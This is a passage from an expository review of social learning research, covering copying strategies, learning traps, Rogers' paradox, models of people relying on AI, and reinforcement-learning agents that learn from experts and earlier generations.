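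The agents had to estimate p themselves, by dividing the number of changes they had seen in the payoffs of known behaviours by the number of rounds they had known them. Other entries used cruder rules. SpyNWork considered only behaviours it had updated in the last 25 rounds, whatever the actual rate of change, and finished 34th in the first stage. A fixed rule could still do well, though. The strategy dynamicAspirationLevel reduced every remembered payoff by a set amount each round and came third in that stage.

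The same formula applies to a stored snapshot of what a group does. Suppose everyone in the group uses the best of five behaviours, and the average payoff across all behaviours is 1. On the day of the recording, copying from the snapshot has an expected payoff of 2.28, the same as copying from the live group, because the snapshot keeps the whole benefit of filtering. If 5% of payoffs change each round, the expected payoff falls to about 1.77 after 10 rounds and 1.10 after 50. If 0.1% change each round, it is still 2.22 after 50 rounds, and copying from the live group would add almost nothing.

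The live group stays near 2.28 if its members keep track of their own five behaviours and switch when another becomes the best. A learner with only the snapshot can use the formula to decide how much to trust the snapshot, but not to find out which behaviour is best now. Outside the tournament, old advice can become worse than a random choice, as when the product recommender still suggests Santa hats after Christmas.

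A live group can also have knowledge that a recording of its behaviour misses. In the 2011 analysis, Rendell and colleagues measured what agents knew separately from what they did. When more than about 70% of learning was social, each of the 100 behaviours was usually known to at least one agent, but most agents performed the same one or two. A recording of this population would have shown almost none of the other behaviours. When the most common behaviour stopped being rewarding, agents could switch to another they knew, and others could then copy them.

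This helps explain why copying did well in the tournament even when payoffs changed quickly, a result that disagrees with earlier theory. *Social learning and memory* reports, as one of the field's most consistent results, that social learning is most useful in fairly stable environments, because social information goes out of date. The copiers in the tournament watched agents who were using their behaviour to earn payoffs at that moment and would soon abandon it if it stopped working. A stored record doesn't drop behaviour that has stopped working, so the warning about outdated information applies better to it.

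### Options the learner has stopped trying

Other people can also help by doing things that the learner avoids. In the restaurant town, the newcomer wouldn't go back to a restaurant with an unlucky first report, so return visits would never correct its score. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) gives the example of someone who has one bad meal at an Indonesian restaurant and avoids all Indonesian restaurants from then on. Psychologists call this a learning trap, a false belief that stops the learner from getting the experience that would correct it.

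Several experiments have created such traps by having participants decide whether to approach each of a series of cartoon bees. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a friendly bee gave 1 point and a dangerous one took away 3. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as spots and double wings. Of every 16 bees, 12 were friendly, so someone who knew the rule could earn 12 points.

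Many participants instead avoided every bee with one of the two features, say all the spotted ones. They earned 8 points and never got stung. Since they learned nothing about the bees they avoided, they had no way of knowing that they were missing a third of the points.

After a period of learning alone, participants watched another player's choices but not the results. In the first experiment, nearly 40% of participants trapped in a wrong rule who watched a player with the correct rule went on to find it themselves. Of those who watched a player with the same wrong rule, 93% kept it. In the second experiment, trapped participants watched a player who was also wrong but avoided bees based on the other feature. About 30% then found the correct rule, which neither they nor the player had known. Watching had led them to try bees they'd been avoiding, and they learned the rule from the payoffs.

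Participants who already knew the correct rule ignored worse examples, but those who had not settled on any rule were less selective. In the first experiment, 48% of the undecided participants who saw a wrong rule adopted a wrong rule, and 49% of those who saw the correct rule adopted it.

Budiono and colleagues found weaker effects. Their participants chose alongside a partner and saw the partner's choice only after each turn. In an experiment with computer-controlled partners, none of the 19 trapped people who continued alone escaped, compared with a third of the 25 who watched a partner with the correct rule. A partner with a different wrong rule gave no significant benefit. Hayes and colleagues suspect that their own participants did better because they watched whole blocks of choices, which made the other player's rule easier to work out. *Decision rule inference limits social escape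 from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) later supported the idea that working out the rule is the main difficulty. Across its five experiments, most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching someone use the best rule, and difficulty inferring it from the choices was a key reason.

A related problem is the hot stove effect, in which a few early losses put people off a risky option that would pay well over time. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* found that most participants still avoided risk when they could learn from others, although the majority was smaller than without social learning. Participants used social information in fewer than 20% of their decisions.

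People can also learn useful behaviour from a machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment with 1,155 people, using puzzles whose best solution required early losses. People tend to avoid such losses, but machines could find the strategy, and people could then learn it and pass it on.

This does not necessarily require a live source. The player in Hayes and colleagues' experiments was an avatar following a fixed rule. The partners in the experiment where a third escaped were also avatars following fixed rules. A stored log of the same choices would presumably have worked as well. The trapped learner needs a record of someone who behaves differently, which more data on its own past choices would not provide.

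### When behaviour is a poor guide

The tournament's agents had a reason to hide their best behaviours, since copiers competed with them for offspring. But they couldn't, because they could earn only by performing a behaviour where others might see it. If an agent with five behaviours could show its second best and hide its best, the copier would get about 1.28 instead of 2.28, losing most of the benefit of filtering.

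Showing off also weakens the filter, because people then choose things for how they look to others. A diner who posts photographs from the most expensive restaurant in town may have chosen it for the photographs, and the food may be no better than average.

In the tournament, a behaviour also gave the same reward to everyone who performed it, but people differ in what they want. If half the people a newcomer watches share his or her tastes and the other half choose for unrelated reasons, copying one of them at random is worth about 1.64. The newcomer can do better by working out whom to copy. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022) proposes that people do this from outward signs, such as someone slowing down or stopping in a promising place. But such judgements can help a false belief persist. As Budiono and colleagues point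 out, someone who avoids Indonesian food can see a long queue outside an Indonesian restaurant and decide that the people in it are misinformed or have different tastes.

Filtering also depends on people finding out when their own behaviour is bad. This is harder with habits of thought than with meals. Sulik, Efferson and McKay found that seeing how others gathered evidence made people even more likely to decide on too little of it. Someone who decides too quickly will often be right anyway, so they may have little reason to drop the habit before others copy it.

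## Why copying can leave a population no better off

The tournament's heavy copiers beat their rivals, but they tended to earn a lower average payoff once everyone played the same way. The anthropologist Alan Rogers had reached a similar result twenty-two years earlier. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), he used a graph and some algebra to show that natural selection can make copying common and still leave a population exactly as successful as it was when nobody copied, a result that became known as Rogers' paradox.

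Many researchers at the time assumed that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, culture must on average help the animals that have it. A single counterexample would refute this, so Rogers invented a species, the snerdwump, and worked out what would happen to it.

### How copying uses up its own advantage

Snerdwumps live in an environment that changes from time to time, and the best behaviour changes with it. Some learn individually, which works but can harm them, much as a rat that tries new foods will sometimes eat poison. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which avoids that harm.

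An individual learner does equally well whatever the others do, but a copier's success depends on how many others copy. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they might copy has learned directly from the environment, so they get information that is only one generation old without having to work it out themselves. They do better than individual learners, and copying spreads. More copiers then end up copying other copiers, and the information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would notice when the environment changed, and the whole population would eventually be doing something useless.

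Somewhere between these extremes, copiers and individual learners have equal fitness, and selection stops favouring either. Individual learners are as fit as they were before anyone copied, so the population's average fitness is also unchanged.

The algebra is short. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, finding the right one costs c, and it changes with probability u from one generation to the next. A share p of the population copies. Every copied behaviour goes back to somebody who learned it individually. The chance that this happened t generations ago is p^(t − 1) × (1 − p), because the chain has to pass through t − 1 copiers before it reaches a learner. The behaviour is still right with probability (1 − u)^t. Adding up over all values of t gives a copier's average payoff:

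(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

An individual learner earns 1 − c. Setting the two equal gives the share of individual learners at which copying stops spreading:

1 − p = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)).

With a cost of 0.3 and a 5% chance of change per generation, the payoffs are as follows.

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
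| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The population gains from copying at first. The average payoff peaks at about 0.81, when a little over 60% copy. But at that point a copier earns about 0.88 and an individual learner only 0.70, so people keep switching to copying until the gain is gone.

Copying leaves the average payoff unchanged, but fewer individuals end up with the right behaviour. When everyone learned individually, everyone had the right behaviour, but learning it reduced each individual's payoff by 0.3. At the equilibrium, the 12% who still learn individually are always right and the 88% who copy are right 70% of the time, so only about 74% of the population has the right behaviour. Copiers avoid the 0.3 reduction, which exactly offsets what they lose through mistakes. Rogers calculated that for a population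 to copy 90% of the time and still match its environment closely (a correlation of 0.9), changes in the environment would have to come 162 generations apart on average, which for humans is nearly 4,700 years.

Making copying more reliable doesn't help either. If the world changed in only 1% of generations instead of 5%, copied information would stay useful for longer, and copying would spread until just 2.4% of the population learned individually, but the average payoff would still be 0.70.

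Simulations produce similar results, though the equality is not always exact. In *The forces at hand* (2026), agents differed in how much attention they paid to others. The most attentive quarter scored 19.93 on average and the least attentive quarter 19.69, so paying attention was good for the individual. When all agents had the same level of attention, the average score stayed between 19.7 and 19.9 at every level below the maximum. At the maximum, where nobody guessed independently, it fell to 16.8.

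Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where they could copy their neighbours and their offspring could settle next to them. In some conditions, plain copying raised the population's average fitness above that of individual learners. In others, copying spread even while it lowered average fitness below that level, which is a worse outcome than any in Rogers' model.

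### The same result with a thousand agents

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates the paradox and then adds an AI. The simulation has 1,000 agents, and the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each time step. An agent is "adapted" if it has the current best behaviour. Individual learning works 66% of the time, and a penalty for using it reduces this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627.

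If everyone learns individually, about 627 of the 1,000 agents become adapted in a step. Adapted agents survive the step with probability 0.93, which leaves 583 of them. The other 373 survive with probability 0.85, which leaves 317. Newcomers who have yet to learn anything replace the hundred or so that died, so the share of adapted agents is

0.627 × 0.93 ≈ 0.583.

Collins and colleagues then let agents copy one another without penalty. Copying works if the copied agent is adapted and the world hasn't just changed. They ran the simulation for 200,000 steps, and the share of adapted agents again settled at about 0.58.

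The formula also gives the share of agents that are adapted for any fixed mixture of copiers and individual learners. If half the agents had to copy, that share would be about 0.54, and if 90% had to, it would be about 0.34. Agents inherit their strategy from survivors, and adapted agents survive more often, so a population that copies too much moves back towards individual learning.

These values show where the population ends up better than how it gets there. By the formula, an agent that copies someone at random succeeds with probability 0.583 × 0.99 ≈ 0.577, a little below the 0.627 for individual learning. So copying would not benefit even the first copier, whereas in Rogers' model it is very beneficial at first.

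### What raises the average

*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* attributes the paradox to oversimplified agents that either always copy or never do. But more complicated agents do not automatically avoid it. In 1995 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that copying leaves a population better off only if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

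When individual learners and copiers coexist, the population's average payoff equals the individual learner's payoff. An improvement that helps only copiers therefore changes how many people copy but not the average. The average rises only if the individual learner's payoff rises.

One way is to learn individually only when it is easy. Becoming Human's *cumulative culture* describes a learner that copies when it has little reliable information and learns individually when that is easy and accurate. Suppose individual learning reduces the payoff by 0.1 on half of all occasions and by 0.5 on the rest. The average reduction is still 0.3, so always learning individually, as an animal that can't copy must, gives an average payoff of 0.70. If everyone learns individually on the easy occasions and copies on the hard ones, half of all behaviour is learned directly from the environment. Copying then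 has a payoff of 0.90, as in the table, and the average payoff is also about 0.90. Nobody would gain much by copying on the easy occasions too, since individual learning already gives them 0.90 on those.

The best-known escape is critical social learning, which means copying first and then learning individually if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added this strategy to Rogers' model. With the values above, copying fails with probability 1 − 0.577 = 0.423. An agent that notices the failure then tries to learn individually, which fails with probability 1 − 0.627 = 0.373. The agent is left with the wrong behaviour only if both attempts fail, so its chance of success in one step is

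1 − (1 − 0.577)(1 − 0.627) ≈ 0.84.

That figure is for a critical learner in a population still at the old equilibrium. Once everyone learns this way, there are more adapted agents to copy, so copying fails less often. Repeating the calculation until the result stops changing gives an adapted share of about 0.89 after deaths, compared with 0.58.

Critical learners take on the burden of individual learning only when they need to, which satisfies Boyd and Richerson's condition. They also start investigating when copied behaviour stops working and the population needs new information, whereas a pure copier would carry on with the old behaviour.

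Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. Once established, it resists invasion by the other two unless copies are very unfaithful, the environment changes a great deal, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning. This resistance depends very little on how often individual learning succeeds. In Rendell and colleagues' grid model, the problem could also be solved by critical learners and by "conditional" learners, who try individual learning first and copy only if it fails. Pure copying still beat both under some conditions.

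All of this assumes that learners can tell when a behaviour is wrong. Rendell and colleagues state this assumption. Their agents know when a behaviour doesn't fit the environment, but not which one would. The assumption is reasonable for a meal, but much less so for a medical treatment that helps slightly more than half of patients.

Rogers' copiers also choose whom to copy at random, and choosing better teachers can help. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (Cox and Adams, 2026) simulated very simple artificial neurons that could learn either of two solutions, one easier to find and the other assumed to be more useful. At the start, 99 agents had the easy solution and one had the useful solution. When agents learned equally from everyone, the majority drew the lone agent to the easy solution. When agents learned more from teachers closer to the useful solution, the lone agent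 eventually drew the other 99 to it.

But the simulation measured how close each teacher was to the useful solution and adjusted the learning accordingly. Real learners would have to find this out themselves, which would take time or effort. Choosing well may also help only up to a point. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* models people who prefer to copy others like themselves. As copying spreads, the accuracy of what they can copy reaches a maximum, but selection can keep favouring copying beyond that point, which brings back the paradox.

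### An AI that learns from everyone

Collins and colleagues simulate a very simple AI that takes on the population's average level of adaptation at the end of each step. If 58% of agents are adapted, an agent that consults the AI becomes adapted with probability 0.58. Consulting it carries no penalty.

Adding this AI left the adapted share at about 0.58. The share still did not rise when Collins and colleagues made copying from other people harder or less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive. This is what Boyd and Richerson's reasoning would suggest, because the AI is another easy way to copy and does not help those who learn individually.

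A language model may not repeat errors in proportion to how common they are. If most of its sources are right, it can give the majority's answer every time. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) analyzed this case for a model trained on what people write. Some people find out the facts for themselves and others ask the model, and both groups write. If finding out lowers a person's payoff by 0.3, people rely on the model until its accuracy falls to 0.70, however well it learns from their text. A model that gives the majority's answer also ends up at 0.70. Its answers take longer to change when a fact changes, because new statements must first outnumber the old ones, so people who found out for themselves must supply 32% of its training text instead of 12%.

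A model can leave people better off on average if their costs of finding out differ. In one of Le's examples, these costs ranged evenly from 0 to 0.6, and 30% of the training text came directly from models. The model's accuracy settled at 0.81, and the average payoff settled at 0.84, up from 0.70 without a model. People with costs below 0.19 kept finding out for themselves, so all of the gain went to the others, and most of it to those with the highest costs. The claim that nobody benefits therefore depends on everyone having the same cost, which is rarely true of real people.

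Collins and colleagues next tried several changes to how people used the AI and how the AI learned.

**Choosing when to consult the AI.** They made the AI unavailable whenever a person could expect to do better by learning individually. People then relied on it much less, but the share of people who were adapted did not change. The rule is applied before anyone sees the AI's answer and uses only its general success rate. Choosing well helps the person who chooses, but the population still gets its new information from individual learners, whose costs and success rate are unchanged.

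The adapted share rose when people could see whether the AI's answer worked and learn individually if it didn't, which is critical social learning with an AI as the source. Collins and colleagues tried worlds that changed in 1%, 10% and 50% of steps, and found an improvement in all three, though a smaller one when change was very fast. The formula for critical learners who copy one another shows why the gain shrinks. When the world changes more often, copying fails more often and more people have to learn individually, so the adapted share falls from about 0.89 with change in 1% of steps to about 0.71 with change in half of them.

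Checking also has to take little enough effort to be worthwhile. In Le's analysis, a checker tests the model's answer, which lowers their payoff by v, and finds out for themselves only if the answer is wrong, which lowers it by a further c. At a model accuracy of 0.70, checking beats always finding out for oneself only if v is less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 when c is 0.3. With v at 0.05, the population settles at an average payoff of 0.93. Some people still ask without checking, and they do as well as the checkers, whose corrections keep the model accurate. Le shows that this mixture is stable, so the average payoff wouldn't drift back to 0.70. Neither study has tested these predictions on real users.

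**Updating it less often.** In this simulation, the AI took on the population's average only in some steps, and people checked its answers throughout. Beyond a certain frequency, more updates made little difference, so a developer could save money by updating less often. Very rare updates lowered the adapted share, especially in a world that changed faster, where old answers go out of date sooner. This simulation comes closest to comparing a live source with a fixed dataset, since an AI that never updates is a stored snapshot of the population. The others compare copying with individual learning.

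**Letting the AI learn for itself.** The AI could also investigate the world directly, which carried a penalty and sometimes failed. When the penalty was small and the AI usually succeeded, the adapted share rose substantially, whether or not people checked its answers. For example, if the AI finds the right behaviour 90% of the time and everyone follows it, the adapted share after deaths would be about 0.9 × 0.93 ≈ 0.84, even if no person learned individually. When the penalty was small but the AI often failed, it kept replacing what it had learned from people with its own mistakes, and the adapted share fell unless people checked its answers.

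**Letting people's skills erode.** In the earlier simulations, consulting the AI had no effect on anyone's ability to learn. In the last set, each consultation multiplied a person's chance of succeeding at individual learning by 0.9. After seven consultations, that chance has fallen from 0.627 to about 0.30, and it never recovers. The people in these runs were critical learners, who depend on individual learning whenever the AI is wrong. The adapted share settled below the level that critical learners reach without this loss of skill.

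People avoided most of the damage when they could also learn from other people, which carried a larger penalty than learning from the AI but did not weaken their skills. Over time they moved to learning from people, and the adapted share stayed high. In another run, the population began with the AI, settled at the low level, and then recovered after the AI was phased out. Collins and colleagues chose 0.9 for illustration, so the simulation doesn't measure how much skill people actually lose. It also leaves out the possibility that working with an AI makes someone better at learning alone, as a good tutor might.

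### What the simulations leave out

An agent in these simulations is either adapted or not, so nobody can improve on what they copied. Rogers listed this as one of the omissions in his own model, where copied information can only lose value. People often start from what others have worked out and add to it. Adding to copied information would be another way to meet Boyd and Richerson's condition, since a learner who starts from a good design needs less trial and error to reach a better one. The incentive to copy remains, however, because others can copy an improvement without doing the work that produced it, as they did in the second tournament.

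The paradox also depends on knowledge going out of date. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the example of Pythagoras' theorem. Few people have taken the time to prove it, but anyone who learned it from others gets an equally correct answer. If u is zero and copies are perfect, copiers in Rogers' formula get a payoff of 1 however many there are, and the average payoff rises towards 1 as copying takes over. If copies are imperfect, the paradox returns even in a world that never changes. By Le's formula, if 5% of copies lose the fact and the cost of finding out is 0.3, about 10% of what the model learns from has to come from people who found out for themselves.

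Collins and colleagues simulated a single AI, but real people can choose among many. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends their simulation to several AI systems that learn from different parts of the population. One averages only the people who learned individually in the previous step. Without guidance, the population settled at 0.578, the usual result. Directing each learner to a suitable source raised it well above that, but somebody has to know which source is suitable, as with Cox and Adams' neurons. Competing systems could also make things worse if they all learned from the same people, because a second system would repeat the first one's mistakes.

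The simulated world has one best behaviour, which is the same for everyone, and any person has a 63% chance of finding it in a single step. An AI that learns for itself can therefore only save people the effort of finding it. Real AI systems now make discoveries of their own, including some that people had failed to make after decades of trying. For problems like these, a person may have almost no chance of finding the answer alone, so the alternative to learning it from the AI is not knowing it. Checking an answer can still be much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Where checking is as hard as discovery, Le's condition fails, and people have to either trust the AI's answer or go without one.

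## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn from experts, earlier generations and rivals

In the simulations of Rogers' paradox, the modellers built copying in, so an agent that chose to copy received another agent's behaviour. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually start without this ability. Such an agent sees an image of its surroundings, in which another agent is a moving patch like any other, and it gets reward only for its own results. If watching others is useful, the agent has to discover this by trial and error.

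### When watching teaches nothing

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied when agents make this discovery. In their game, Goal Cycle, an agent must repeatedly visit three identical tiles in the right order on a 13-by-13 grid. It earns 1 point for the first tile it enters and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 for each wrong one. The tiles are in new places in every episode (one play of the game), and nothing on the grid shows the order. An agent can find the order by trying tiles or by watching the two experts that share the grid. Agents turn from red to blue as they earn points and back to red after a mistake, so a successful agent is easy to recognise.

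All the agents that trained alone ended up entering one tile and then stopping. Three tiles have only two possible orders, so a blind guess at the second tile loses 0.25 points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25). An agent that remembered the result would more than recover this loss later, but a beginner hasn't yet learned to remember it, so it learns not to guess.

Agents that trained beside experts with a standard reinforcement-learning method did no better. After an episode, such a method changes the agent's network in proportion to

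Σ ∇ log π(a | s) × R,

summed over the steps of the episode. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent gave to its action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the network that would make this action more likely, and R is the reward that followed. Ndousse and colleagues give the example of a beginner that watches an expert open a door to a goal but never reaches the goal itself. Every R is zero, so the sum is zero and the network stays as it was. The beginner has seen how to open the door and learned nothing from it.

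Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the agents an auxiliary task, an extra training objective alongside reward. The agent had to predict the next image from the current one and its own action. Since the experts' movements change the next image, the network has to represent what they do, even in an episode without reward, but the task doesn't require the agent to copy them. In most runs with this task, the agent ended up scoring higher than the experts, although in some it failed to learn the game at all.

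The successful agents beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried tiles and took the penalties, then following once the order was clear. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles, the agents no longer learned to rely on experts. As in Rogers' model, copying helps when finding out for oneself carries a penalty.

The experts had learned the game without anyone to follow, starting with a small penalty that the researchers raised step by step. So the experiment shows that experts can get a beginner past an obstacle that stops it when it trains alone, but so can a well-planned series of easier tasks.

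### New places, and no expert

Ndousse and colleagues next moved the trained agents, without further training, to environments with new experts. One was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which has six possible orders instead of two, and another was a maze with a single goal. The original experts did badly in both, scoring far below zero with four tiles because they kept entering the wrong tiles. Agents that had learned to use experts followed the new experts and did better than the original experts in both environments. In the maze, they still outperformed the comparison agents when two other agents moved at random.

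Agents could also become dependent on experts. Ndousse and colleagues followed one agent that at first solved the game mostly by its own exploration. After about 500,000 episodes it relied on the experts, and its score without them fell. When the researchers continued training from that point but removed the experts from 75% of episodes, the agent could both use experts and solve the game alone. It did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, because those had never found the right strategy.

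How much a learner depends on its expert also varies with how it uses what it sees. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that searched a walled 10-by-10 grid for rewards, with an expert present for ten episodes and absent for the next ten. Some learners tended to move towards the expert. Others raised their value estimate for any action they saw the expert take. Each kind had two versions, one that learned a map of the grid and one that did not.

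While the expert was there, all four did better than the better solo learner. Once it left, the followers without a map fell below even the weaker solo learner, because they had learned little about places off the expert's path. The learners that had raised their value estimates performed steadily, while the followers with a map kept improving and overtook them. Keßler and colleagues built the tendency to copy into these learners, so their experiment tests the lasting effects of copying, not how it arises.

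### Remembering the route after the expert has left

Ndousse and colleagues' agents could follow an expert through a new place, but they had not learned to repeat the route after the expert disappeared partway through an episode. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent at Google DeepMind that could repeat the route after the expert disappeared. They described it first in a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and then in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

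Their game is a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, with coloured spheres in a landscape of bumps and obstacles. The agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. It may go round the cycle in either direction, so with five spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is 2 in 24, or 1 in 12. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured what the agent got from the expert with a cultural transmission score:

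½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for only the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, 0 and E/2 in these conditions, for a total of ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the route has a total close to 1, and one that does equally well without the expert has a total of 0.

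In a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent went through all of these stages. Its transmission score rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, approached 1 as it learned to remember, and then fell back towards 0 while it kept earning more points. By then it was testing possible orders by itself and no longer needed the bot. A transmission score near 0 can therefore mean either that an agent has learned nothing from an expert or that it no longer needs one. An agent trained without an expert never learned to test orders, so the expert had helped the first agent learn a skill that it eventually used alone.

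Bhoopchand and colleagues trained further agents with one ingredient missing, repeating each condition ten times.

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Carries information from one moment of an episode to later ones | The agent scored nothing |
| An expert | Shows a correct route | The agent learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing |
| Expert dropout | Makes the expert vanish and reappear at random during an episode | The agent followed but could not remember the route |
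| Attention task | Trains the network to predict where the expert is | The agent treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
| Worlds that vary and get harder | Adjusts features such as size, bumpiness and obstacles to the agent's progress | The agent hardly learned in complex worlds |

The agents without expert dropout earned points sooner in training, because following an expert is easier than remembering. Memory becomes useful to the agents when the expert keeps disappearing.

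Adjusting the worlds kept the transmission score between 0.75 and 0.85 during training. This stopped the agent from outgrowing the bot, because the bot always had something new to show it. Training on the hardest worlds from the start mostly failed, and worlds of random difficulty worked only for some tasks.

The trained agent could repeat a route for several periods of 900 steps after a single period with the expert, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. To check that the agent had learned the route from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a test from animal research. The expert bot went round the cycle in one of two equally good directions, and in 1,000 trials the agent went the same way in every cycle it completed. According to the preprint, the agent could still learn and remember a route when up to 30% of the bot's movement was noise.

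But if the bot showed a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had left, despite the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this uncritical copying to the agent's training with near-perfect experts, and suggest training with experts of varied quality and with different aims. Varying the aims matters because, as *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) points out, an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another.

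These methods have not carried over easily to other settings. In *The SocialAI school*, agents mastered training environments in which a partner gave them cues, but failed to use the cues in new contexts. They also failed to learn to imitate within an episode.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested Ndousse and colleagues' auxiliary task in a game like Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and fight zombies. An agent that could not see the experts reached an average of 15.4 of the 22 possible achievements. An agent that could see them averaged 14.4 without the auxiliary task and 15.4 with it. The corresponding transmission scores were about −0.06 and −0.01, each with an error of about 0.08.

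Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods give agents little ability to learn from others in this game. However, their experts averaged only 15.8 achievements, so agents could gain almost nothing by learning from them. An agent that matched the experts exactly would have had a transmission score of 0.03, too small to detect in this experiment. A fairer test would need experts that do much better than a solo learner.

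Other agents did help in another way, by changing the world rather than by showing anyone what to do. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time. Groups of beginners reached some of the harder achievements more often than a lone agent did, though their overall scores were similar.

### A live expert or a recording

Of these experiments, Ndousse and colleagues' test of behaviour cloning comes closest to comparing a live source with a fixed dataset. They trained some agents on stored records of the three-tile experts. In all the new places, these agents scored even lower than the experts they had imitated, while the agents trained beside live experts did much better.

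This doesn't show that live experts make better training material, because the two groups also had different objectives. The cloning agents were rewarded for matching the recorded actions, whether or not those actions would have earned points in their own position. The other agents learned by earning points, and found that following a successful agent was a good way to earn them. None of the experiments here compares identical learners trained beside a live expert and beside a replay of that expert.

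There is reason to think the replay would work quite well, because the "human expert" in Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests was itself a recording. A member of the team played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the route to the agent, which could not bump into the recorded figure or affect it. The agent still reached a transmission score of 0.85 in the preprint's tests with four spheres. It did need a demonstration from the world it was in, because a recording from an earlier world would have shown the order for that world instead.

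A learner that has already practised may need only one demonstration. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) had agents first practise reaching goals they set themselves, without rewards or demonstrations. Given a single demonstration, the agent works out the demonstrator's goal and uses its own skills to reach it. This approach outperformed earlier methods for imitating from one example.

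A live teacher has a clearer advantage when the learner can choose what to see. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), a learning agent requested human demonstrations of the navigation problems that were hardest for it. It reached expert level sooner than agents whose teachers chose what to demonstrate. Both groups had live teachers, so the gain came from letting the agent choose. When people chose, they often gave redundant demonstrations because they misjudged what the agent needed.

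### Adding to what earlier generations learned

An experiment with one expert and one learner can't show whether improvements would build up over generations. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained chains of agents in which each generation watched the one before it. They asked whether a chain would do better than a single agent that learned for as long as all the generations combined.

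In one task, agents guessed a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, earning 1 point for each correct digit and losing 1 for each wrong one. In another, they looked for goals in the right order on a small grid, and in a third they planned a short route between cities.

Agents can pass on what they learn in two ways. In the first, accumulation within memory, the network's weights stay fixed, and only the contents of its memory change as it works on a new puzzle. In the digit task, each agent gets four attempts, and an attempt ends at the first mistake. The agent sees the previous generation all the time in the first attempt, about two thirds of the time in the second, a third in the third and never in the last, when it has to rely on what it remembers and can work out. The next generation then watches it repeat that last attempt, so it can start from about where its predecessor got to.

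To do this, the agents must first learn to use a predecessor. Cook and colleagues taught them with an oracle, a scripted partner that could see the answer but sometimes made mistakes. Agents trained with a very accurate oracle accumulated less, because they relied on it and had little reason to explore. Those trained with a very inaccurate one did not learn to use others at all. The best accuracy depended on the task and was higher in the grid task, where an agent first has to find its predecessor and keep it in view.

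In accumulation within weights, a generation lasts for a whole training run on a fixed puzzle. Each new agent starts with random weights, so it can learn from its predecessor only by watching it. The agent learns by reinforcement in a world that includes the predecessor, which it sees less and less often as training goes on.

Both kinds of chain did better than a single lifetime of equal length on all three tasks. On the digit task, later generations that accumulated within memory outperformed the inaccurate oracles used in their training. With accumulation within weights, the second generation on that task outperformed an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. On the city task, outperforming such an agent took two generations of accumulation, and later generations brought little further improvement.

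Part of the advantage within weights came from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time can remain too strongly influenced by what it learned early, a problem known as primacy bias. Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of a solo agent's network also helped. Combining resets with watching earlier generations worked better than either alone, which suggests that watching them contributed to the advantage too.

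The comparison may still favour the chains somewhat. The equal budget covers only one agent's lifetime per generation, but each generation had three to eight agents, and on the grid and city tasks the next generation watched only the best of them. For accumulation within memory, the chains had also trained with an oracle that could see the answer, while the solo agents had not.

Predecessors in these experiments had stopped learning and did not react to their successors. When agents accumulated knowledge within memory, a predecessor only repeated its final attempt. The chain improved because each generation added its own discoveries to what it had watched. Rogers left this improvement on copied behaviour out of his model.

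### Rivals that keep setting new problems

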